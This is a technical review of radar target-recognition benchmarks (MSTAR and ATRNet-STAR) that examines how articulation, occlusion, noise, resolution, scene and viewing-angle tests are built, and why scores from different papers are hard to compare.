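The public MSTAR release has real images of vehicles with moved parts, but none of vehicles partly hidden behind something. Researchers therefore test occlusion by editing images, as they do for noise and lower resolution. The real images are good evidence that a program can recognise a tank whose turret has turned, but they cover so few vehicles that they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Edited images are weaker evidence about occlusion. A high score with half the vehicle erased means that the other half is enough to identify it, but a real wall or tree changes the image in ways that erasing does not reproduce.

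### What a turned turret changes

When a turret turns through an angle ψ, a point r metres from its axis moves 2r sin(ψ/2) metres. For a turn of 45°, a hatch one metre from the axis moves 0.77 m, or two and a half MSTAR resolution cells. The muzzle of a gun five metres from the axis moves 3.8 m, or about 13 cells.

Turning a tank's turret changes the angles of its faces to the radar, so some bright points go dark and others appear. The image then combines the hull from one view with the turret from another, which never happens when the gun faces forward. Points on the hull can also change, because the turret shades a different part of the deck and forms different corners with it.

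### What the public data allow

Wise and colleagues count 743 chips with moved parts, about 5% of the vehicle chips. These chips show only the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23/4 and one T-72, at 30° and 45°. Each vehicle has at least two parts that differ from the ordinary images, such as the turret and hatch on the T-72.

In an invented example, a program trained at 17° recognises 98% of the T-72's chips at 15°, 90% at 30° with the turret forward and 75% at 30° with the turret turned. Of the 23-point drop, 8 points come from the new angle. The other 15 come from all the differences between the two sets at 30°, including the turret, the hatch and the ground, since the chips with the turret turned come from different scenes. A tester cannot divide those 15 points further, because the release has no chips of this tank with its turret turned in the old scene or forward in the new one. Without the turret-forward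 chips at 30°, a tester could not separate the effect of the angle from the other effects either.

Training on the ordinary chips at 30° and testing on the articulated ones at the same angle is cleaner, but few researchers seem to do this. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's list of the most common extended tests on MSTAR covers depression angle, version, noise, occlusion and resolution, but not articulation. The mixed-angle test of Huang and colleagues apparently includes articulated chips, but pools them with ordinary ones.

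### Recognition from the points that stay in place

Bhanu and Jones, at the University of California, Riverside, ran the main experiments on articulation. In *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations* (Bhanu and Jones, 1999), they identified vehicles with moved parts using reference images of the same vehicles in their normal state. *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) gives a fuller account. Their method ignores the vehicle's outline, which changes when the turret turns, and relies on individual bright points, many of which belong to the hull. This avoids storing a separate image for every turret position.

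The program works as follows:

1. It separates the vehicle from the background, finds the pixels that are brighter than all eight of their neighbours, and keeps the 38 strongest.
2. It takes each of the 703 possible pairs of these points and measures how far apart they are along the radar's line of sight and across it.
3. It looks up each pair of distances in a table built from the reference images. Each entry gives a vehicle, an azimuth, and the position and strength of the two points that produced it.
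4. If the strengths roughly agree and the vehicle would not have to shift by more than five pixels within the chip, the entry counts as a vote for that vehicle, azimuth and shift. The program also looks up the neighbouring distances, so a point may be one pixel out of place.
5. The vehicle with the most votes wins. If its total is below a threshold, the program answers "unknown".

Pairs of points on the hull all vote for the same vehicle, azimuth and shift. Pairs that include a point on the turned turret spread their votes over many wrong combinations, so they have little effect on the result.

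Jones and Bhanu built reference tables for the T-72 and the ZSU-23/4 at 30°. They tested the program on the same two vehicles at the same angle, but with the turrets turned to 315° (45° to the right). For the first three rows of the table, they compared the 40 strongest points in each pair of images.

| Measure | T-72 | ZSU-23/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Points that stay in exactly the same pixel | 17.2% | 15.7% |
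| Points that stay within one pixel | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| Points that stay within one pixel at similar strength | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Chips recognised when "unknown" is allowed | 98 of 98 | 92 of 94 |

When the program had to choose one of the two vehicles, it was right on all 192 chips with any number of points from 14 to 40. Even if the chips were independent, 192 successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. The program also had only two possible answers, and the researchers tuned the settings to give the best results on these images.

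The BRDM-2 was a harder test. It was not in the reference table, so the right answer was "unknown". Without a threshold, the program classified every BRDM-2 as a T-72. With the threshold used in the table above, it still classified 32 of 254 chips (13%) as T-72s.

The table probably overstates the share of points that survive. Jones and Bhanu counted matches after shifting one image to the position that gave the most, and they acknowledge that this can add false matches. Some points would match by chance even without the shift. If 40 points lay at random in a region of 800 pixels, a given point would have a 5% chance of sharing its pixel with a point in the other image and a 36% chance of having one within a pixel. On that assumption, only about a third of the points would have to survive to produce the observed 56%.

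"Similar strength" is also a loose condition. It means agreement within 9% on the scale

S = 100 + 10 log₁₀(P)

where P is the power of the echo. At P = 1, S is 100, and a change of 9% is 9 decibels, or a factor of eight in power. The program works because many weak agreements point to the same answer, even though few of the points are truly unchanged.

The problem looked easier in simulated images. Jones and Bhanu also used XPATCH, software that computes radar images from three-dimensional models, to produce images of three tanks with turned turrets and a Scud launcher with its missile raised. In these images, 48% of the points stayed in exactly the same pixel, about three times the share in the real images. A simpler version of the program, with four possible answers, recognised 93% of 2,520 simulated images. It made no errors on the T-80 or the launcher and did worst on the M1A1, recognising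 84% of its images. The M1A1 has a much larger turret than the other tanks, and only 38% of its points stayed in place.

### Erasing part of a vehicle

Reports from the MSTAR programme mention images of vehicles behind earth banks and walls, but the public release does not include them. Outside researchers therefore start with an image of a fully visible vehicle and remove part of it. In the simplest version, they set the vehicle's pixels to zero from one side inwards until they have removed the intended share. In the work surveyed by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, the usual levels are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, on the ten-type standard test with one serial number per type. They conclude that most groups of methods, including convolutional networks, sparse representation and methods based on scattering centres, still perform well.

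Bhanu and Jones (2000), in *Recognizing occluded MSTAR targets*, applied their voting program to this problem and recognised highly occluded vehicles. In their experiments, the two researchers removed bright points instead of pixels:

1. They took the strongest points in a chip, for example 40.
2. They removed a set share of them, starting from one of four sides: the near side, the far side, or either end along the flight path.
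3. They put the same number of points back at random positions around the vehicle, with random strengths, as a stand-in for echoes from the obstacle.

This is a harder test than filling with zeros because the program must handle false points as well as missing ones. If n of the original points remain, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs available as evidence falls much faster than the number of points.

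| Share removed | Points left | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 780 |
| 50% | 20 | 190 |
| 70% | 12 | 66 |
| 80% | 8 | 28 |

With 70% of the points removed, the program still identified the vehicle correctly in 3,410 of 3,420 test cases (99.7%), choosing among the BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23/4. The right vehicle received only slightly more votes than the number of pairs left. This would be very unlikely if the reference and test images came from separate recordings, because the points would then be in slightly different positions. The remaining points almost certainly come from the reference images themselves. The test therefore measures how well the program recognizes a known image with parts missing, without the ordinary differences between two images of the same vehicle.

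The score also depends on which other vehicles the radar might see. When the researchers removed 70% of the points from the BRDM-2 as well, a threshold of 65 votes rejected all but 2.5% of its chips. But a fully visible BRDM-2 collects more than 65 votes, so rejecting it would require a threshold of about 200. The program could then recognise vehicles only up to about 50% occlusion.

Combining occlusion with articulation lowered scores more than either did alone. On simulated images with four possible answers, the simpler program scored 98.6% with 60% of the points removed and 93% with parts moved. With parts moved and only 30% of the points removed, it scored 70%. The combined test used 20 points per image instead of 40 or 50, which may explain some of the loss. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate the combined effect of two changes from separate tests, as Higdon also argued. The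 real images could not provide a comparable test because they include only two suitable vehicles, and even a poor program often guesses right between two.

A percentage is a crude measure of how much of a vehicle is missing. If the radar views a T-72 hull measuring 7 m by 3.6 m from the side, erasing 30% from the front removes 2.1 m of its length. Erasing 30% from the side nearest the radar removes a strip 1.1 m wide along the whole hull, including the bright line where the armour meets the ground. A single average over all directions hides this difference.

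### What a real obstacle does

An obstacle can affect a vehicle behind it through shadow or one in front of it through layover. The table shows how far the shadow and layover extend from a ten-metre-high obstacle, such as a building or a dense tree, on flat ground.

| Depression angle | Shadow reaches behind the obstacle | Layover reaches in front of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 37 m | 2.7 m |
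| 30° | 17 m | 5.8 m |
| 45° | 10 m | 10 m |
| 60° | 5.8 m | 17 m |

A car parked 8 m behind the building is in its shadow at 15° but in full view at 60°. If the car is 8 m in front instead, the building does not affect it at 15°, but the building's echoes cover the car at 60°. Testers who simulate occlusion usually choose a side and a percentage to hide without considering the viewing angle, even if no obstacle could produce that result. For example, an obstacle behind the vehicle cannot put it in shadow, so hiding only the far side requires something overhead, such as branches.

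Setting pixels to zero roughly imitates shadow but does not imitate layover, in which the echoes of the tree and the vehicle arrive together and interfere. If both have amplitude *a*, the pixel can have any value from 0 to 2*a*, depending on their phases. The vehicle's bright points are still present in the echo, but some fade, others brighten and new ones appear among them, so a program has no simple way to tell which points belong to the vehicle.

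The radar's receiver adds noise to every pixel, so even shadow is not made of zeros. A patch of exact zeros with a sharp edge therefore marks the missing area, and a program could learn to disregard it. An edit that erases only the vehicle's pixels also leaves its shadow whole, whereas the shadow of a wall in front of the vehicle would merge with the vehicle's own. *Occluded SAR Target Recognition Based on Center Local Constraint* describes a neural network that uses shadow features to make recognition more robust to occlusion, and tests it on MSTAR. Those features can help only if the vehicle's shadow is still visible in the image.

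A physical simulation can include some of these effects. Jones and Bhanu used XPATCH to simulate a T-80 with a second tank parallel to it, about two metres away. The second tank, which was not in the reference table, blocked part of the view and added its own bright points, and radar waves bounced between the two tanks. The program recognised the T-80 in 99.4% of views when the T-80 was in front and 96.1% when the other tank was. Most failures came when the second tank stood broadside to the radar, directly in front of the T-80. The obstacle in this test is more realistic than those in the edited chips, but XPATCH had also overestimated how many points persist when a turret turns, so scores on real radar images would probably be lower.

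ATRNet-STAR contains measured images of the same effects. Liu and colleagues compare one SUV, a Chang'an CS75 Plus, on bare soil, at a factory and in woodland. At the factory, the shadows of buildings and roadside trees can hide the vehicle and weaken its echo. In the woodland, nearby trees overlap it in the image and add their own echoes. The comparison supports their view that simulating occlusion by filling with zeros differs from real occlusion. Their benchmark includes no simulated occlusion or noise.

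These images are realistic, but they do not form a controlled occlusion test. A tester cannot sort them into 10%, 20% or 30% hidden, and the ground and surroundings change along with the obstacle. Networks trained in open scenes do badly at the factory, but their low scores there do not measure the effect of occlusion alone. The hardest cases are also missing, because annotators could not label vehicles that were too heavily hidden. Woodland and bare soil have the same 11 vehicle types, angles, bands and polarisations, which should give 8,448 images each, counting both slant and ground range. Bare soil has all 8,448, while woodland has 8,094, or 4% fewer, which gives a rough idea of how many are missing.

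A better experiment would record the same vehicle on the same ground, once without an obstacle and several times with a screen or wall at measured positions. The difference between the recordings would then be due to the obstacle, and the tester would know how much of the vehicle it hid.

### Added noise and lower resolution

The usual noise test adds random values to the standard 15° chips at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 decibels. The noise has a tenth of the signal's average power at 10 decibels and ten times the signal's average power at −10 decibels. In the survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, combining sparse representation with scattering centres gave the best results, though the leading methods hardly differed. Liu and colleagues note that the all-convolutional network of Chen and colleagues is not robust to noise, despite its high accuracy in many other tests.

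Even the lowest level, −10 decibels, is less of a problem for a method that relies on bright points, because a point with 100 times the average power of the chip is still ten times stronger than the average noise. The weak parts of the image, such as the edge of the shadow, disappear first.

Noise is easier to imitate than an obstacle, provided the tester adds it to the complex pixel values before computing the magnitudes, which is close to what happens in a radar receiver. Adding noise directly to the magnitudes is less realistic and can produce negative brightness. Either way, the test covers only receiver noise, not other effects such as blurring from errors in the aircraft's measured path or a change in speckle.

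Resolution tests go from 0.3 m to 0.7 m in steps of 0.1 m. Most methods in the survey score around 95%, and one convolutional network reached 100%. Of all the edited tests, this one can come closest to a real measurement. MSTAR chips include phase, so a tester can reduce the resolution almost exactly as a coarser radar would. The tester uses a Fourier transform to recover the frequencies and directions that produced the chip, then discards the outer part. Going from 0.3 m to 0.7 m keeps 43% of the bandwidth and 43% of the range of directions, or 18% of the data.

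The usual test covers a narrow range of resolutions, however. At 0.7 m, a T-72 hull still covers about 50 resolution cells, roughly the minimum that Dudgeon gave for template matching. At 1 m, where the templates of Novak and colleagues performed poorly, it covers about 25. The test may therefore stop just before recognition becomes difficult.

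## Can scores from different papers be compared?

Scores from different papers often cannot be compared. Two teams may both report a score for an extended operating condition on MSTAR but have used different vehicles, angles and image sizes. Even on the same test images, training the same network differently can change its score by several points.

### Many tests with few names

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature up to 2020, and more than 33 extended tests. Some of the standard tests include only the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, so random guessing scores 33% on them, compared with 10% on a test with ten types. To compare methods, the two researchers had to limit their survey to the few set-ups that many others share. Even their list of these set-ups mistakenly leaves the BRDM-2 out of a ten-type test and labels a T-72 (serial number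 812) as a BMP-2.

Many researchers number their extended tests, but the numbers have no agreed meaning. The table compares three numbering schemes. The labels for Chen and colleagues come from the public reimplementation of their network.

| Label | Chen and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | *Discriminative models for robust image classification* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOC-1 | four types at 30° | three types at 15°, 30° and 45° | T-72 variants, four possible answers |
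| EOC-2 | configuration and version variants | four types at 30° | four types at 30° |
| EOC-3 | – | version variants | – |
| EOC-4 | – | added noise | – |

Chen's network scored 96.1% on its EOC-1, but this isn't directly comparable with an EOC-1 score from Fu and colleagues. Chen's test is at 30°, while theirs extends to 45°, where methods in the 2020 survey averaged only 76%.

Some researchers use descriptive labels instead. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) uses EOC-D, EOC-C and EOC-V for depression angle, configuration and version, while *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) uses EOC-D, EOC-CV and EOC-VV. These labels are clearer, but they can still leave out part of what a test changes. Li and colleagues' EOC-Scene test uses 1,772 training chips from one area of grass and 743 test chips from two others, all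 at 30° and 45°. These numbers exactly match the Air Force counts of ordinary and articulated chips for the BRDM-2, the ZSU-23/4 and one T-72. The test chips therefore almost certainly differ in the position of turrets and other moving parts as well as in scene, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated from the score.

Two papers can use different individual vehicles even when the test has the same name and the same vehicle types. For the configuration test, Chen and colleagues trained on the BMP-2 with serial number 9563, but *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists C21. The number of possible answers can also change within a single results table. In *SARATR-X* (2024), the standard test has ten types and the configuration test has four, so guessing gives 10% on the standard test and 25% on the configuration test.

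### Different crops and training methods

Researchers also cropped the images to different sizes. Fu and colleagues used 64 × 64 pixels, Chen and colleagues 88 × 88, and Huang and colleagues 128 × 128. MSTAR pixels are about 0.2 m apart, so a T-72 hull covers about 630 of them, or 15% of the smallest crop, 8% of the middle one and 4% of the largest. The largest crop contains about 4.5 times as many pixels outside the hull as the smallest, and a network can use those pixels to recognise the place instead of the vehicle.

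A small crop can also remove useful information. At a depression angle of 15°, the shadow of a turret 2.2 m high is about 8 m long, but a 64-pixel crop extends only 6.4 m from its centre. The crop can cut off the end of the shadow, which indicates the vehicle's height.

The effect is small for a good network on the standard test. When Shaya blanked everything outside the central 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.5%. That 0.6-point drop is still larger than the difference between many published methods. The effect may be larger on extended tests, since removing the background and shadow raised the score of Chen's network at 30° and lowered it on the configuration test, by four or five points in each case.

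Training methods can matter much more. Several teams have trained the network of Chen and colleagues again, with these results:

| Who trained it | Standard test | Four types at 30° | Configuration test | Version test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 99.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| *AConvNet pytorch* | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.1% | 89.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
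| *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* | 98.4% | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 87.0% | – | – | – |

The lowest score comes from training on 90% of the usual chips without any altered copies. The other scores on the standard test agree to within about a point, but those at 30° differ by almost seven points.

This makes it hard to say how much a new design improves on an old one. Li and colleagues' design, HDANet, scored 96.3% at 30°. It beats their retrained version of Chen's network by 6.8 points, but Chen's published score by only 0.2 points, or about two chips. The larger figure is probably the better estimate of what the design adds, because the same team trained both networks and averaged five runs of each. But the older network may do better with a training method that Li and colleagues did not use. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), a scheme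 for rating large models for radar images, also warns that developers may choose weak or selective baselines.

Differences in training can also affect comparisons within one paper. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition*, Chen's network scored 98.4% and VGG16, a network designed for photographs, scored 92.8%. These scores do not rank the two networks fairly, because Chen's network trained on many shifted 88-pixel crops, while VGG16 trained on whole 128-pixel chips without altered copies. The researchers chose this difference deliberately, to compare their own method with the use of shifted crops.

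### A new network for each test

Researchers often train a separate network for each extended test, using only the vehicle types in that test. *AConvNet pytorch* uses one network for the ten-type standard test, another for the four types at 30°, and one each for the configuration and version tests, even though those two tests have the same 996 training chips. High scores on all four tests therefore do not show that one network could achieve them all.

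An operator knows the depression angle and could select a network trained for it, but nobody knows beforehand that the vehicle in an image is one of four types or that it is a variant. A real system therefore needs one network, or one fixed rule for choosing between networks, that works without this information about the vehicle.

Combining the usual training sets would not solve the problem. The T-72 with serial number A64 is a training vehicle in the four-type test at 30° but a variant excluded from training in the configuration test. A network trained on both sets would therefore be tested on a tank from its own training data.

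Huang and colleagues proposed "once-for-all" evaluation in 2023 to deal with this. They train a network on ten vehicles at 17°, one of each type, and use part of the remaining 17° chips for validation. They do this with 90%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the chips, and repeat each experiment five times. The trained network then takes three tests, always with ten possible answers:

- **OFA-1** has 2,425 chips of the same ten vehicles at 15°.
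- **OFA-2** adds 778 chips of two BMP-2s and two T-72s that were not in training, for a total of 3,203.
- **OFA-3** is the mixed-angle test, with 3,093 chips of three types at 15°, 30° and 45°.

The table gives the results for training on 90% of the chips. OFA-2 contains all of OFA-1, so subtracting the correct answers on OFA-1 from those on OFA-2 gives the accuracy on the unfamiliar vehicles alone.

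| Network | OFA-1 | OFA-2 | Unfamiliar vehicles only (calculated) | OFA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-PIHA (Huang and colleagues' design) | 98.2% | 96.2% | 90% | 66.1% |
| MS-CVNets | 96.8% | 94.3% | 87% | 66.8% |
| CA-MCNN | 94.6% | 92.8% | 87% | 49.4% |
| FEC | 92.3% | 86.2% | 67% | 58.8% |
| ResNet18 | 90.2% | 89.5% | 87% | 52.3% |
| ESF | 89.8% | 85.4% | 72% | 58.0% |
| Network of Chen and colleagues | 87.0% | 84.5% | 77% | 57.2% |

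These networks have different strengths, and comparing separately trained networks could not have revealed the differences. CA-MCNN is third on the familiar vehicles but last on the mixed angles. FEC is fourth on OFA-1 but last on unfamiliar vehicles, where ResNet18 beats it by 20 points.

The calculated column also partly fills a gap in the usual variant tests, which have only four possible answers. With ten answers, including the T-62, the best network still recognises 90% of the chips of individual BMP-2s and T-72s that it was not trained on, about eight points below its average for vehicles it was trained on. Some of that difference may come from the two types, since networks often confuse them even when trained on the same individual vehicles.

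A more rigorous evaluation only partly explains the low scores that Huang and colleagues attribute to it. OFA-1 has the same vehicles and the same number of test chips as the smaller form of the standard test. They report scores for Chen's network of 99.25% on the standard test and 87.0% on OFA-1, so the difference must come mainly from training. The network did better with 50% of the training chips (92.5%) than with 90%, and its results varied by five or six points between runs, which suggests that the training was unreliable. The new information is how each network's score changes from OFA-1 to the other two tests.

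The protocol also mixes easy and hard chips. Familiar vehicles make up 76% of OFA-2, and 27% of the chips in OFA-3 are at 15°. Separate scores for unfamiliar vehicles and for each angle would be more useful and need no further training.

Other researchers have adopted the protocol. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it in *LDSF*, together with a second protocol called "less-for-more", and so did the 2025 study of a knowledge-informed neural network. But it has not become the norm. In 2025 Fu and colleagues still defined a separate list of training vehicles for each of their tests of angle and version.

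### Test images that everyone has seen

Because the MSTAR test images and their labels are public, researchers can tune a program to them without training on them. For example, someone might try ten designs and publish the one with the best test score. Other researchers then start from the published design and choose among new designs in the same way. Part of each improvement may be luck with these particular images.

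Stopping training when test accuracy is highest has the same effect. The accuracies in *AConvNet pytorch* come from different epochs (passes through the training data): 29 for the standard test, 17 for the 30° test, 95 for the configuration test and 88 for the version test. The documentation plots test accuracy during training and refers to a "best model", so the developer probably used the test scores to choose when to stop.

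Knowledge of the test can also influence the training images. Camus and colleagues examined the SAMPLE data set, which pairs simulated images with real MSTAR images. Its vehicle models closely match the real vehicles in the test, and the vehicles have identical positions in both sets. When the team removed this alignment and added variants of two types, the best accuracy fell from 91% to 49%, so the original score depended heavily on a match that nobody could arrange for an unknown vehicle.

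How much test-set tuning inflates a score is an empirical question. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks with images, signals or text. For each network design, they tried 30 settings and compared two ways of choosing the best: by accuracy on separate validation data or by accuracy on the test itself. They measured the inflation as

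Δ = A(λ_test) − A(λ_val)

where A is test accuracy, λ_test is the setting with the best test score and λ_val is the one with the best validation score. The inflation was real but often small compared with other sources of variation, such as how the data were divided. If everyone tuned on the test, the ranking of the designs barely changed. A comparison was unfair if only some did.

This is fairly reassuring about the standard test, where training and test images are very similar, but less so about extended tests. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test data from the same pool, so a setting that did well on one usually did well on the other. On MSTAR, the validation chips are typically at 17° and give little guidance about which network will do best at 45°, so someone who uses the test scores to choose a network has much more to gain.

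The variation between runs gives a rough estimate of this advantage. For MS-PIHA, the standard deviation is 0.4 points on OFA-1 and 3.1 points on OFA-3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best run by its test score would then add about 0.6 points on OFA-1 and 4.8 points on OFA-3, without any improvement in the method.

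With sealed test data, the organisers keep the labels secret and score the answers themselves. If they also limit the number of attempts, developers cannot choose designs by their test scores. But this protects only the scores that researchers obtain this way. GLUE, a set of language tests, has secret test labels, but Fregonara and colleagues point out that the developers of several well-known language models tuned and reported results on its public development data instead.

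### What the proposed repairs would fix

Fixed official splits would remove most of the confusion over names, vehicles and class lists, and ATRNet-STAR has them. Liu and colleagues complained that non-standard protocols hindered comparison, so they defined seven experimental settings, tested 15 methods and released a shared code library. This is a large improvement on MSTAR, but the ranking of networks can still depend on how they were trained. On the official test with new scenes, Liu and colleagues reported 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Shaya found the reverse order on the same split, with ConvNeXt at 22.8% and SARATR-X at 16.8%.

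A fixed split can also make the test too easy. The standard ATRNet-STAR test divides the chips at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, which count as separate chips. For any test chip, the chance that at least one of the other three polarisations is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Almost every test chip therefore has a matching training chip that shows the same vehicle in the same place from the same direction.

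Hiding the test labels, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf proposed, would do the most to prevent researchers from tuning their methods to the test. The MSTAR labels are already public, so a test with hidden labels would need images that have not been released. ATRNet-STAR's annotated test images are also public, so its test will become less independent as more researchers use it.

Training with several random seeds (different random starts) makes it harder to present a lucky run as typical. Huang and colleagues used five runs and Shaya used three, and both reported the mean and standard deviation. But more runs on the same chips do not reduce sampling error.

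For tests of a new angle, Shaya recommends that researchers report the angle gap and say whether every network trained on the same number of images. This would prevent researchers from crediting a new design with a gain that came from more images or a smaller gap. The official ATRNet-STAR angle test always uses the same 15° images for training, so its angle gaps and number of training images are clear. Even when both are reported, scores from different angles are only roughly comparable, because accuracy in Shaya's experiment varied widely at the same gap.

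Shaya also recommends two controls, one in which a network sees only the vehicle and one in which it sees only the background, which require two extra training runs per test. Researchers would have to report the size of the area they blanked and, if the vehicles are off-centre, check whether the position of that area reveals the vehicle's class. These controls would show how much a network could gain from the background in each crop, though they would not make scores from different crops equivalent.

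The tools for this already exist. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used SARbake, a public set of masks that divide MSTAR chips into vehicle, shadow and clutter. The masks come from 3D models, so some do not fit the real image exactly, but they would give everyone the same boundaries between regions. ATRNet-STAR supplies a box around each vehicle, which Shaya used for the controls, but its official benchmark does not include a background-only test.

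*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* rates published evidence instead of running new experiments. Its reviewers give credit for fair baselines, a clear protocol, and available code, weights and data. This could encourage better reporting, but it cannot convert scores from different tests to a common scale. Finding out which of two networks is better still requires training both with equal care and testing them on the same image chips.

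## What do the newer tests with 40 vehicle types show?

On ATRNet-STAR, the two most accurate networks lose 7 to 13 percentage points when the radar's band or polarisation changes, but 70 to 80 points when the scene or the direction of view changes. Across the ten networks in the official benchmark, scores on the standard test are a poor guide to which network will do best in a new scene or from a new direction.

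### How the seven tests divide the images

Liu and colleagues defined two standard tests and five extended ones. Each extended test is meant to change one condition. The table gives the split for the ground-range images.

| Test | Training images | Test images | Number in training | Number in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | random 70% | the other 30% | 68,091 | 29,284 |
| SOC-50 | random sample, plus the ten MSTAR types | another random sample | 18,071 | 17,603 |
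| Scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 77,791 |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 22,520 | 74,855 |
| Azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 18,636 | 78,739 |
| Band | X | Ku | 27,711 | 27,763 |
| Polarisation | HH | VV, HV, VH | 24,361 | 73,014 |

In the last row, H and V stand for horizontal and vertical polarisation. The first letter describes the wave the radar sends, and the second the wave it receives. The band test leaves out the city because the radar used only the X band there. For the depression test, the published table repeats the image counts of the polarisation test (24,361 and 73,014), probably by mistake, so the depression figures above come from Shaya's counts of the released images at each angle.

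The random split makes SOC-40 an easy test. SOC-50 is harder because it has about 360 training images per type, compared with about 1,700 in SOC-40. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on SOC-50 rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images.

The extended tests also have much smaller training sets than SOC-40, so some of the accuracy drop that seems to come from the extended conditions is due to having less training data. Shaya trained a ConvNeXt on 28,800 of the SOC-40 images and scored 90.8%, while Liu and colleagues scored 96.0% with all 68,091. The training methods also differed, but five points is a reasonable first guess at how much accuracy drops when more than half the images are removed.

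### The published scores

The table shows five of the ten networks in the official benchmark.

| Test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet | LDSF | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| SOC-50 | 81.6% | 85.2% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 59.2% |
| Band, X to Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% | 79.5% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Band, Ku to X | 84.6% | 89.1% | 79.8% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
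| Depression angle | 43.1% | 39.9% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Azimuth | 21.1% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 29.0% |
| Scene | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 12.9% |

Pretraining on radar images seems to help SARATR-X most when training images are scarce, as in SOC-50, but the network still misidentifies the vehicle in four out of five images from new scenes.

### New bands and polarisations

The X-band radar works at 9.6 GHz and the Ku-band radar at 14.6 GHz (wavelengths of 3.1 and 2.1 cm). Both have the same bandwidth, so they separate points along the line of sight equally well. A corner on the vehicle therefore appears in the same place in both images and differs mainly in brightness. ConvNeXt scores 7.6 points lower on the Ku band than on SOC-40. By the rough estimate above, the smaller training set could explain most of that drop.

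The test is also easy because, in the sandstone scene, the radar recorded every view in both bands and all four polarisations. Each Ku-band test image therefore has X-band training images of the same vehicle in the same scene from the same direction, and the polarisation test has the same overlap. A network that recognises the ground around a vehicle can keep using it in both tests. Shaya did not run the background controls on these tests, so it is unclear how much of the 83% to 89% depends on the vehicle.

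Two of the three new polarisations, HV and VH, are effectively the same test, because a radar that sends and receives from the same place measures almost the same echo in both. ConvNeXt scores 82.4% on one and 82.7% on the other. Networks that use phase lose far more accuracy on the new polarisations than the others do. One of them, MS-CVNet, falls from 80.9% on SOC-40 to 49.0%.

### New directions of view

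In the azimuth test, every training image shows a vehicle from somewhere within one sixth of the circle. Outside the city, the radar recorded only one direction every 30°, so a network trains on just two or three directions per vehicle at each depression angle. The results vary a lot around the rest of the circle:

| Test azimuth | Distance to the nearest training azimuth | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | ViT |
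|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to 120° | 0° to 60° | 26.2% | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| 120° to 180° | 60° to 120° | 13.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| 180° to 240° | 120° to 150° | 19.9% | 23.0% | 20.8% |
| 240° to 300° | 60° to 120° | 10.6% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| 300° to 360° | 0° to 60° | 36.6% | 46.7% | 44.4% |

All ten networks do best between 300° and 360° and worst between 240° and 300°. Vehicle symmetry probably explains much of this. If 0° is head-on, a car at 330° is nearly the mirror image of the same car at 30°, a direction in the training set. The sector from 60° to 120° is just as close to the training directions, but it contains side-on views, which are unlike anything in training. Between 180° and 240° the vehicle is furthest from its training directions, yet nine of the ten networks do better there than between 120° and 180°. Turning a vehicle by 180° leaves its outline in the same orientation.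 The size of the angle gap therefore poorly predicts the loss of accuracy for azimuth, unlike for depression angle.

The three best networks on this test, ViT, SARATR-X and HiViT, are all transformers, which compare every patch of the image with every other patch. ViT comes first here, although it comes last on SOC-40. Liu and colleagues kept some early layers fixed while training the transformers, because training all the weights led to overfitting. The transformers' advantage on this test may therefore come from the fixed layers and not from the type of network.

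### New scenes

In the scene test, the ten networks are trained on open ground and tested among buildings and trees. They score between 12.9% and 33.6%, and ConvNeXt scores 4.2% in woodland. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks could not separate the vehicles from a complex background. In November 2026, Shaya tested this by controlling the network's input.

Shaya placed an 80 × 80 pixel square over each vehicle in its 128 × 128 pixel chip. One network was trained and tested on whole chips, another on chips with everything outside the square blanked, and a third on chips with the square blanked. A fourth received only the square's position, to check whether the vehicle's location in the chip revealed its type. The results are averages over three training runs.

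| Input | Held-out chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle square only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Within the training scenes, a network can identify three quarters of the vehicles from the background alone. On SOC-40, a network also scores 63.3% with the vehicle blanked, which is 25 times chance. In new scenes the background is nearly useless, and a network that has learned to rely on it does worse than one that was never given it. Blanking the background raises accuracy by eight points, with gains in the city, the factory and the woodland.

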